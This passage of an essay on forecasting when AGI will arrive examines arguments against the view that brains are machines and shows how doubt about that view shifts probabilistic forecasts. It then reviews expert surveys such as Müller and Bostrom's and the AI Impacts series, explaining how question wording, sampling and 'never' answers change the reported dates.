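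Dreyfus was largely right about rules that people write by hand, but programmers have got around his objection by letting the machine learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than the best existing chess program by playing against itself. Nobody wrote down how it should judge a position. The computer follows exact instructions for its arithmetic, but they aren't rules about how to play chess well.

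Dreyfus, who later refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey, considered this possibility in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He accepted that neural networks don't need explicit rules. But a network can generalize from the same examples in many ways, and he thought it would generalize as people do only if it had something like their bodies, needs and upbringing. Language models have got surprisingly far with none of these, perhaps because they learn from text written by people who had all three. But they also make mistakes no person would make, so he wasn't entirely wrong. His prediction has held up best in physical work, where Brooks finds that robot hands have improved very slowly.

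### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith don't appeal to a soul or to new physics. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue roughly as follows, and they kept to this position in the second edition of 2025, after language models had become widely used:

1. Human intelligence comes from the brain and body, which form a complex system. Its parts interact in changing ways, it constantly takes in energy, and it never settles into a fixed pattern.
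2. Nobody can make a mathematical model that captures the behaviour of such a system well enough to reproduce it.
3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. So no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

Weather forecasting shows the difficulty, because small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. If the errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error roughly a thousandfold. Landgrebe and Smith think conversation is even harder to predict. Speakers change the subject, pursue their own purposes and give words new meanings, so past conversations aren't a representative sample of future ones.

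Landgrebe and Smith seem to confuse predicting a system with doing what it does. A weather model can't tell you whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but it can produce a realistic year of weather. Likewise, a machine can talk to people by saying sensible things, without predicting what a particular person would say next. People do this without a mathematical model of anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that meteorologists know the equations for air and water, while nobody has equations for a mind. Machine learning weakens that answer, because training can produce a working program without anyone writing such equations.

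They predict that machines will never master human language or social life. In a 2019 paper, *There Is No General AI*, they argued that no computer can pass the Turing test. They meant a test with a longer and more open conversation than Jones and Bergen's five-minute one, so that experiment doesn't refute them. But by 2026 people were holding long conversations with language models on any subject they liked, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such conversation is mathematically impossible for machines.

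Their point about a changing world is more convincing. Reese made the same point when he told Wiltz that machine learning assumes the future is like the past. A system that stops learning when its training ends will gradually fall behind, and Hassabis still counts continuous learning among the unsolved problems. But people also struggle when the world changes, and showing that no machine could keep up would take a further argument.

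### The proof that AGI is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thought is computation, so they accept that a program with human abilities exists. They try to prove that nobody can find it by learning from data in a realistic time. To do this, they imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who has several advantages over any real one:

- Dr. Ingenia can collect examples of situations and what people do in them, with no errors or bias.
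- Any learning method is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that would do the job certainly exists, and it fits in the available memory.
- The standard is very low. The method needs only a small chance of success, and the resulting program has to choose human-like behaviour only slightly more often than it would by guessing.

In symbols, B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The program A has to satisfy

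Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

where n is the number of bits needed to describe the situation. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat 1% by a margin of ε(n). This margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

A problem is intractable if the work it takes grows faster than any fixed power of n. For example, if every extra bit doubled the work, another 100 bits, or about a dozen letters of text, would multiply it by 10³⁰. The proof that Dr. Ingenia's problem is intractable works by contradiction:

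1. It starts with a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The solver gets examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers. Either a short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the solver has to work out which.
2. Suppose that some fast method could solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.
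3. Give that method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if they were situations and human behaviour. Run it many times and test the programs it produces on new examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If none does, there is no perfect program.
5. The fast method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible, no such method exists.

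Like most results of this kind, the result depends on assumptions that computer scientists widely believe but have not proved, such as P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", very unlike a human mind. They say the same of systems meant to reproduce a single broad ability, such as language or reasoning.

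Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the third step. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns designed to be unbreakable codes. Dr. Ingenia's examples come from people, and a method could learn human behaviour quickly without solving Perfect-vs-Chance, because it could still fail on the codes. The proof shows only that no method can quickly learn every such pattern, and computer scientists had known something similar since the 1980s.

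He shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that programs can already do. The mathematics stays the same if you replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that no program can learn to classify those photographs, although researchers trained one to do so in 2012. It would even imply that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

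Whether human behaviour is learnable depends on its structure, which the proof leaves out. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, which excludes most conceivable patterns. Learning methods are also built to learn some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, have a design that makes natural images especially easy for them to learn. Guerzhoy says only that nobody has proved that researchers can't find an equally good design for human thought, not that they will.

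Defenders of the proof could try to show that some human behaviour is as hard to learn as a code, perhaps because people can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy answers that people have small working memories and do long calculations on paper. Learning becomes easier if the training data include what they wrote down. If the data leave it out, the task may be impossible, but for a reason unrelated to intelligence, just as nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

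In his later paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process can feasibly produce a creature with human-level language, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks intelligence is intractable to produce. It is less decisive against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution didn't have to match the behaviour of an existing species. Any species that could talk and reason would have done. But AGI doesn't have to match human behaviour either. A chess program can beat every human player without choosing the moves people would choose, and a machine could do the full range of intellectual work without imitating people.

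Van Rooij and colleagues predict that rigorous tests will always show AI systems to be very unlike people. They also write that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like is "not testing it critically enough", so it is hard to imagine a result they would accept as a refutation. Language models already seem to do well by the theorem's low standard, since they guess the next word of human text far more often than chance. However, the theorem doesn't rule out success in simple situations, and it doesn't specify how complex a situation must be before failure should begin.

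A better test is whether each extra hour of task length multiplies the cost by the same factor. If it did, exponentially growing budgets would add only a fixed number of hours each year. METR's time horizons have instead doubled every few months while budgets grew exponentially, which suggests that the cost has been rising more like a power of task length. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because METR measures whether a system finishes its task, not whether it behaves like a person. But it suggests that developers have not yet run into the kind of barrier the theorem describes, at least in software.

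## What doubt about brains as machines does to a forecast

None of the arguments against the machine premise is conclusive, but nobody has proved the premise either. A careful forecaster will therefore be less than 100% confident in it, and has to work out how that doubt affects her dates. In March 2020 Reese told the podcast *This Anthro Life* that the question has no middle ground, because either people can make a human in a laboratory or they can't. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true can still be 60% or 95% confident in the premise, just as a doctor can be 60% sure that a patient has a disease.

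### A forecast in two parts

The forecaster can make one forecast on the assumption that the premise is true and another on the assumption that it is false. She then averages them, giving each the weight she thinks it deserves:

P(arrival by t) = p × F₁(t) + (1 − p) × F₀(t)

- **t** is a number of years from today.
- **P(arrival by t)** is the probability, all things considered, that AGI exists within t years.
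- **p** is her credence in the premise, meaning how confident she is that it is true, from 0 to 1.
- **F₁(t)** is the probability that AGI exists within t years if the premise holds.
- **F₀(t)** is the probability that AGI exists within t years if the premise fails.

This is a basic rule of probability, so it holds whatever numbers she uses. It also requires her to separate doubt about whether a computer could match the brain at all, which lowers p, from doubt about how soon people will find the right program, which lowers F₁. Landgrebe and Smith would set p close to zero. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is computation, so they would set p close to one but keep F₁ close to zero for decades.

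The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that if the premise holds, the median wait for AGI is 20 years, and there is a 90% chance that it arrives within 100. Suppose also that the wait is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This shape suits waits because they can't be negative but can turn out to be very long. It is symmetrical in ratios, so AGI is as likely to come in under a fifth of the median time as in over five times the median. The 10% date is therefore 4 years away. In symbols,

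F₁(t) = Φ(ln(t ÷ 20) ÷ 1.256)

where ln is the natural logarithm, Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and 1.256 is the spread that puts the 90% point at 100 years. If the premise fails, suppose that AGI never comes, so F₀ is always zero.

The overall probability reaches a given level q in the year when F₁ reaches q ÷ p. If p = 0.95, for example, it reaches 50% when F₁ reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or 52.6%, which takes about 22 years.

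| Credence in the premise (p) | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 years | 20 years | 100 years |
| 0.95 | 4 years | 22 years | 153 years |
| 0.9 | 4 years | 24 years | Never |
| 0.6 | 6 years | 67 years | Never |
| 0.2 | 20 years | Never | Never |

If doubt about the premise lowers p from 1 to 0.9, the 10% date comes only about four months later and the median four years later, but the 90% date disappears. The 10% date moves so little because F₁ has to reach 11% instead of 10%, and it is rising quickly at that point. The 90% date disappears because F₁ would have to reach 100%, which it never quite does.

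How far the dates move depends on the shape of the curve. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, with the same median of 20 years, then 5% doubt would delay the 90% date only from 66 years to 85. Whatever the curve, as long as F₀ is zero, someone whose credence is below 0.9 can't have a 90% date, and someone whose credence is below 0.5 can't have a median either. Some people seem to reason this way, since 16.5% of respondents in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* chose "never" for the 90% date and only 4.1% did for the 50% date.

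The last row of the table shows that someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the premise is false, but accepts the illustrative waits, still sees a 10% chance of AGI within 20 years. In the 2020 podcast, Reese called himself unconvinced and said he didn't know that people aren't machines. Someone in that position still has dates for AGI, even if they are late. Only the firmer view he took later, calling general intelligence "literally impossible" in Gamwell's *How Humans Learned to See the Future with Byron Reese*, justifies leaving out the early dates.

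### Who answers "five hundred years"?

Someone who rejects outright the premise that brains are machines, and thinks nothing else could produce AGI, should answer Reese's question with "never". Someone who answers "five hundred years" must either doubt the premise only partly or have some other reason for expecting AGI to take that long.

Partial doubt can produce an answer of 500 years, but only within a very narrow range of credences. In the example, a forecaster has a median of 500 years only if her credence in the premise is about 0.503. At 0.51 her median is 266 years, and at 0.50 she has no median. If she gives Reese her 90% date instead, she needs a credence of about 0.905 to say "five hundred". At 0.91 she would say 355 years, and at 0.90 she would say "never". Hardly anyone knows their own confidence to within one percentage point, so many of Reese's longest answers are unlikely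 to have arisen this way.

Reese's own tally suggests a different cause. He asked guests on *Voices in AI* whether they thought general intelligence was possible, and his reports of the result vary slightly. In March 2020 he said that 95% of more than a hundred guests had said yes. He told Squirro's podcast *Redefining AI* that it was 97 out of 100, and he told Gamwell that 96% of his guests thought people were machines. The investor Esther Dyson was one of the few who disagreed, arguing that machines don't have souls. Another guest suggested that a single neuron might be more complicated than a supercomputer and operate at the smallest scale physics allows.

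Whichever count is right, nearly everyone who gave Reese a date accepted that AGI was possible. Rejection of the premise can therefore account for only a handful of the answers in his range, and most of the spread between five and five hundred years must come from disagreement about F₁. (A yes-or-no question does hide some doubt. A guest who was 85% confident would presumably have said yes, although she should have had no 90% date.)

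Other remarks about the podcast fit this explanation. According to Wiltz, Reese also asked guests whether AGI was possible with the techniques then available, and most said no. In Voices in AI's *Episode 111*, Robert Brooker, who chairs an industrial technology company, says that most guests he had heard put AGI a hundred or several hundred years away. Reese had told Foerch that the consensus was more like 20 to 25 years. These accounts conflict, unless Brooker happened to hear an unusual selection of guests. But on either account the typical guest accepted the premise, so accepting it evidently doesn't commit anyone to a date.

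### The premise doesn't supply a date, and a date may not need the premise

Reese believes the premise settles much more than this. He told Squirro's podcast that if people are machines, then someday we will build a mechanical person, and it will double in capability every two years. If people aren't machines, he said, "no machine can ever do what a person does". In terms of the formula, he thinks F₁ eventually reaches one and F₀ is always zero, but neither claim follows from the premise.

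The premise implies that a program with human abilities exists, but not how to find it. Mathematics has many cases in which something certainly exists but nobody can find it. If someone multiplies two secret prime numbers of about 300 digits each and publishes the result, everyone knows that it has two prime factors, but an ordinary computer using the best known method would need longer than the age of the universe to find them. Searching for an intelligent program may be far easier, because people can make partial progress and learn from it, but the premise doesn't guarantee that. Kurzweil and Brooks both think that a machine could in principle match a person, yet the dates they gave Ford are 171 years apart.

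Machines could still match people if brains are not machines. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and early attempts to copy the way birds flap mostly failed. A spreadsheet does the work of a roomful of clerks without anything like their understanding of arithmetic. AGI is defined by the intellectual work it can do, so a machine could qualify even if the human mind does the same work in a way that no machine can copy. If Penrose is right that mathematicians have an insight no program can reproduce, a program might still find nearly all the proofs they need by another method, such as trying a huge number of possibilities and checking them.

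The comparison with aircraft is limited because an aeroplane only has to fly. It is faster than any bird, but nobody requires it to land on a branch or find its own food. A definition of AGI that covers the full range of intellectual work leaves less room for substitutes. If even one necessary kind of work depends on something that only a non-physical mind has, no alternative method will ever do it. A forecaster who is unsure whether this is the case should set F₀ somewhere between zero and F₁.

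Her choice changes the later dates considerably. The next table repeats the row for p = 0.6 under three assumptions about what happens if the premise fails. "Slow success" means machines eventually match people's work by other means but take five times as long, with a median wait of 100 years and a 90% chance of success within 500.

| If the premise fails | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
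| AGI never comes | 6 years | 67 years | Never |
| Even chance of slow success or never | 6 years | 46 years | Never |
| Slow success is certain | 6 years | 37 years | 264 years |

If slow success is certain, the median falls by 30 years and the forecaster has a 90% date again. The 10% date is still about 6 years away, because a method that typically takes a century adds very little probability in the first decade. Her view of F₀ therefore barely affects her forecast for the next ten years, and she would learn more about that period by studying current AI systems. Slow success is also another way to reach the far end of Reese's range, since someone who rejects the premise outright but is sure that machines will reach AGI by other means would have a 90% date 500 years away.

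### How machine performance should change p

A forecaster shouldn't keep the same credence whatever machines turn out to do. Bayes' rule gives her new credence after she sees a result:

new p = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here a is the probability she would have assigned to that result if the premise holds, and b is the probability she would have assigned to it if the premise fails. Her credence in the premise doesn't change if a and b are equal, and it rises a lot if a is much larger than b.

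Reese told *This Anthro Life* in 2020 that he liked to test chatbots by asking which is bigger, a nickel or the sun, and that until recently he had never found one that could answer. A program has to work out whether "nickel" means the metal or the coin, and then compare two things that people don't normally compare. Like his question about the two trout, this requires transfer learning. Language models now answer the nickel question easily.

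A forecaster in 2018 might have had a credence of 0.6 in the premise, with all her doubts resting on Reese's claim about this ability. Suppose she gave machines a 50% chance of managing it by 2026 if the premise was true and a 5% chance if it was false. If machines succeeded by then, her credence would rise to 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05), or about 0.94. In the original example, where AGI never comes if the premise is false, her median wait would drop from 67 years to 22.

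Suppose she has Searle's doubts instead. Searle doesn't predict that machines will fail at any task, so good answers are equally likely whether he is right or wrong. So a equals b, and her credence stays at 0.6. No performance could change her mind, but this doubt gives her no reason to forecast a later date.

Most doubters have several reasons, and when a prediction based on one of them fails, the others are unaffected. Suppose that only 10 percentage points of the forecaster's 40% doubt rested on the claim about transfer learning, and the other 30 came from ideas that implied nothing about it. The same success would then raise her credence from 0.6 to only about 0.66, and even completely refuting the claim couldn't raise it above 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67. So recent progress should change people's credence a lot if they based most of their case on specific failures, as Landgrebe and Smith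 did with open-ended conversation. It gives people with vaguer doubts much less reason to abandon them.

She needs to choose a and b before she sees the result. An objector who responds to every success by saying he meant something harder is in effect raising b afterwards, which lets him protect any credence forever. Supporters of the premise can cheat in the same way by excusing every failure. If machines had still been unable to answer Reese's question in 2026, the forecaster whose doubts all rested on it should have lowered her credence from 0.6 to 0.44.

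A long wait without AGI is also evidence against the premise. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.9 in the premise and uses the original example. If 20 years pass without AGI, she should lower her credence to 0.82, because AGI had an even chance of arriving in that time if the premise was true and no chance if it was false. After 100 years without AGI, her credence would be 0.47. By then, she should also suspect that the premise is true and that her estimate of F₁ was much too optimistic.

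New results can also change F₁ directly, and this affects forecasts more for people who already accept the premise. If a forecaster with a credence of 0.95 becomes certain of the premise, her median wait shortens from 22 years to 20. If she instead sees evidence that research is moving twice as fast as she thought, and halves all her waits, her median shortens to 11. Someone like Reese may need to decide what people are before he can forecast anything, but most forecasters would gain more from better measurements of progress.

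### How many people accept the premise

No large survey has asked about the premise in quite this form, but several come close. The oldest is a set of votes at AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College from 13 to 15 July 2006. The conference celebrated the 50th anniversary of the summer project that started the field and set out to assess how far AI had come and where it should go (Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). The proposal for that project was based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. The AI@50 organizers asked participants when machines would do so, and the participants answered with wireless voting devices.

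Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results and printed three of them:

| Earliest date | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence (123 votes) | People understand the brain's mental steps well enough to simulate thought (89 votes) | People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought (110 votes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within 10 years | 5% | 18% | 11% |
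| 11 to 25 years | 2% | 10% | 14% |
| 26 to 50 years | 11% | 21% | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 21% | 14% |

(The 18% includes the 6% who thought people already understood enough. On the same question, the longest wait on offer was "within the next 100 years or more".)

The other columns make it doubtful that the 41% were rejecting the founding idea of the field. Fifty people said that machines would never simulate every aspect of intelligence, but only 15 said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought. Thirteen fewer people voted on the second question. If everyone who voted on the second had also voted on the first, then at least 22 people must have thought that simulating human thought would become feasible but would still leave something out, even if all 13 who skipped the second question had said "never"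 to the first.

AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that voters may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. It also repeats his warning that many of them were probably students. Müller and Bostrom mention funded graduate students as well as prominent researchers. The "never" votes on understanding the brain aren't quite votes against the premise either, because some routes to AGI don't require that understanding.

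Philosophers are more divided than AI researchers. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 of 7,685 invited philosophers completed, 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and 32% favoured non-physicalism. Physicalism covers only part of the machine premise, so the 52% should not be used as a credence in the whole premise. In the original example, a credence of 0.52 would mean a median wait of 184 years.

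A non-physicalist can still expect AGI. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that consciousness is not physical, but in *The Singularity* (2010) he argued that human-level AI will probably exist within centuries unless something prevents it.

Other answers in the survey show how loosely these views are connected. Asked about Searle's Chinese room, 67% said the room doesn't understand Chinese and 18% said it does. If the people who answered that question were typical of the whole sample, at least 19% of philosophers are physicalists who think the room doesn't understand it. The most popular theory of consciousness, with 33%, was functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does and not by what it is made of. It is the closest option to computationalism, the view that the right program would think whatever hardware it ran on. About 39% thought some future AI systems would be conscious,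 and 27% rejected this. None of these questions was about whether a machine could do a philosopher's job.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked how likely it was that no AI system would ever have subjective experience, defined as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings. The median answer was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. The means were higher, at 29% and 37%, because some people in each group were nearly certain that no AI would ever have it.

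Reese said on Squirro's podcast that only about 20% of the general public believe they are machines, based on a show of hands at his talks. That seems to conflict with the 25% figure, which implies that a typical American thinks AI will probably have experiences someday, but both results could hold if many people dislike being called machines without ruling out a machine that feels.

Doubt that machines can have experiences should affect an AGI forecast only if the forecaster thinks human-level performance requires experience. Dreksler and colleagues listed various tasks, and there was none for which a majority of researchers considered subjective experience necessary for human-level performance. Most of the public did consider it necessary for working as a therapist or judge and for writing complex books. Doubt that machines can feel therefore gives many members of the public a reason to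 expect AGI late or never, but it usually doesn't give researchers one.

The survey gave some respondents no way to express this kind of doubt. They had to name the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having subjective experience, without the option of "never". The public's median 90% date was 2075. But the median member of the public saw a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, and someone who believes that can't consistently give a 90% date.

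## What expert surveys asked and what they found

Most dates quoted as expert opinion come from surveys of AI researchers. In the best-known surveys, the dates by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of reaching a given milestone range from 2040 to 2164, partly because the surveys used different milestones and different methods of summarizing the answers.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 answers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* gives each group's median dates:

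| Group | Replies | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| People at two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
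| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom coined the term because they expected familiar ones, such as "artificial general intelligence", to put some people off. They later thought they should have explained whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most people work in. A machine that could replace drivers, cashiers and office clerks might cover a large share of workers but only a small share of professions. Bostrom described the milestone to Reese as "everything that humans can do", which is much harder to satisfy than either reading.

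Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They were then asked by what year they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such HLMI would exist. For each probability, they chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

### Medians, means and "never"

The means are much later than the medians:

| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
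| Median | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Mean | 2036 | 2081 | 2183 |
| Standard deviation | 59 years | 153 years | 396 years |
| People who answered "never" | 2 | 7 | 28 |

Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so an unusual answer could be far later than the rest but not far earlier. If one of the 142 people who gave a 90% date had changed it from 2100 to 5000, the mean would have risen by 20 years and the median wouldn't have moved. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the mean, is also a poor guide, because one standard deviation before the mean 90% date is 1787, a year nobody could have chosen.

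A log-normal curve describes them much better. If the waits from 2013 follow log-normal curves with the medians and means in the table, their standard deviations should be about 54, 157 and 434 years. The actual figures are 59, 153 and 396. You'd expect the late means if people disagree about whether the wait is two, five or ten times as long as somebody else thinks, so a separate group with extreme views isn't needed to explain them.

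The averages leave out everyone who ticked "never". This makes the 90% date too early, because someone who thinks HLMI will never have a 90% chance of existing belongs after everybody who named a year. If we put the 28 "never" answers there and assume that the other 142 people all gave a year, the median falls between the 85th and 86th answers, at about the 60th percentile of the dated answers. Müller and Bostrom put their raw data on the website of Müller's PT-AI conferences, but the page now has only a reference to the paper, so we estimated the corrected dates from the log-normal curve. It puts the 90% date at around 2100, 25 years later than the published one. The correction moves the 50% date by only about two years, to 2042, and barely changes the 10% date.

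Some answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. When asked earlier which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, about 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven people answered "never" for the 50% date, so most of those 30 apparently later named a year by which HLMI would have an even chance of existing. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough.

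### Who answered, and who didn't

People from the AGI conferences gave 42% of the answers. They had chosen to attend a meeting about building general AI, and they replied at a higher rate than anyone else. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticizes the survey on these grounds, and adds that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, which it defines as the most cited authors. The criticism is fair, but including the AGI group made the headline date only eight to ten years earlier. The other three groups had median 50% dates of 2048, 2050 and 2050, so the median without the AGI group must be between 2048 and 2050.

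It's hard to know how the people who didn't reply would have answered. Dreyfus, who was a main speaker at the 2011 conference, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". If many others refused for the same reason, the survey missed the people most likely to answer "never".

Müller and Bostrom tried to check whether the people who hadn't replied held different views. They picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The one from the philosophy conference gave a 50% date 55 years later than that group's median, while the two cited authors gave dates that were, on average, earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry, but acknowledged that the sample was very small. The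 check also missed anyone who would not answer even when pressed, apparently including Dreyfus. Because 71 of the 100 most cited authors never responded to the survey, the true median for that group could be almost any date.

### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts has run a larger survey four times, with nearly identical questions each time, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals, so it doesn't rely on people who attend meetings about AGI.

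The survey asks about two milestones, both stricter than Müller and Bostrom's. HLMI here means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents are asked to judge what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

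| Survey | Researchers | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, then changed it slightly after cleaning the data. The 2138 comes from adding the 122 years reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) to 2016.)

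The date for HLMI moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022, but by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys and presumably changed many respondents' minds. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that this made little difference to opinion.

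AI Impacts published the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they can't reflect anything AI systems did in 2025 or 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the survey's organizers think it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on.

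Non-response is a problem here too. About 21% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied in 2016, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. One reader commenting on Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. That would bias the answers about risk more clearly than the dates, since an unworried researcher might think AGI is far away, or might expect it soon and think it will go well.

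### Why would full automation take 56 years longer?

In 2023 the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but they didn't give full automation a 50% chance until 2116. It seems full automation should come no later than HLMI, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The researchers also gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037. Their two forecasts for full automation fit a constant chance of about 0.74% a year, which implies a 16% chance by 2047.

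AI Impacts often gives different versions of a question to random subsets of its respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered about full automation. Chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap between their forecasts, because it was more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they mention several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. That can't explain much by itself, because researchers would have to put the chance of such a disruption before 2047 at two in three or higher to get from 50% down to 16% this way.

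Another possible explanation is that respondents answer questions about particular jobs before the one about full automation. They first say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 suggestions, ahead of science with 77 and health care with 56. Anyone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate has a specific reason to give a late date, while someone who reads "every task" may picture only fairly ordinary tasks.

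This explanation seems the most plausible, and other answers in the same survey support it. Researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but only 24 years to reach HLMI. Mathematicians sometimes solve such problems, so solving them arguably counts as part of "every task", and people who gave the earlier date for HLMI probably weren't thinking of it.

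Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may estimate when employers will actually replace workers, despite the instruction. Adoption can take decades, so the average could shift a lot even if fairly few people misread the question.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. It gives the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asks how likely the milestone is within each. Both sets of answers are points on a probability distribution over arrival dates, so they should give the same result. In 2023, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 17 years away according to respondents who named years, and 34 years away according to those who named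 probabilities.

The first group therefore gave HLMI a better than even chance of arriving within 20 years, while the second group, asked directly for that chance, gave a lower one. Earlier surveys found the same pattern. Perhaps people hesitate to assign a high probability to something so dramatic, but don't feel they are doing so when the form supplies the "50%" and they only fill in a year. Grace and colleagues don't know which version of the question gets more accurate answers, so they weight both equally.

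Smaller changes in wording also affect the estimates. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave an even chance that within 25 years AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that within 50 years it could automate 99% of them.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* describes an older poll in which 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

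### Who is asked

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the conference people attended affected every forecast they made. Those at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were less uncertain than those at two broader AI conferences. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

People who work at an AI company are further from the average than any of these groups. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think AI will by then be able to do at least 80% of what they do now, while only 5% of American workers say this about their own jobs. Staff see new systems early, but they also chose to join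 a company that expects rapid progress, and their jobs may be easier than most to automate.

Researchers seem to underestimate how much they disagree. AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their view of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive differed from a typical AI researcher's. 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot", but AI Impacts describes their actual forecasts as disagreeing a lot.

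### How a survey turns many answers into one date

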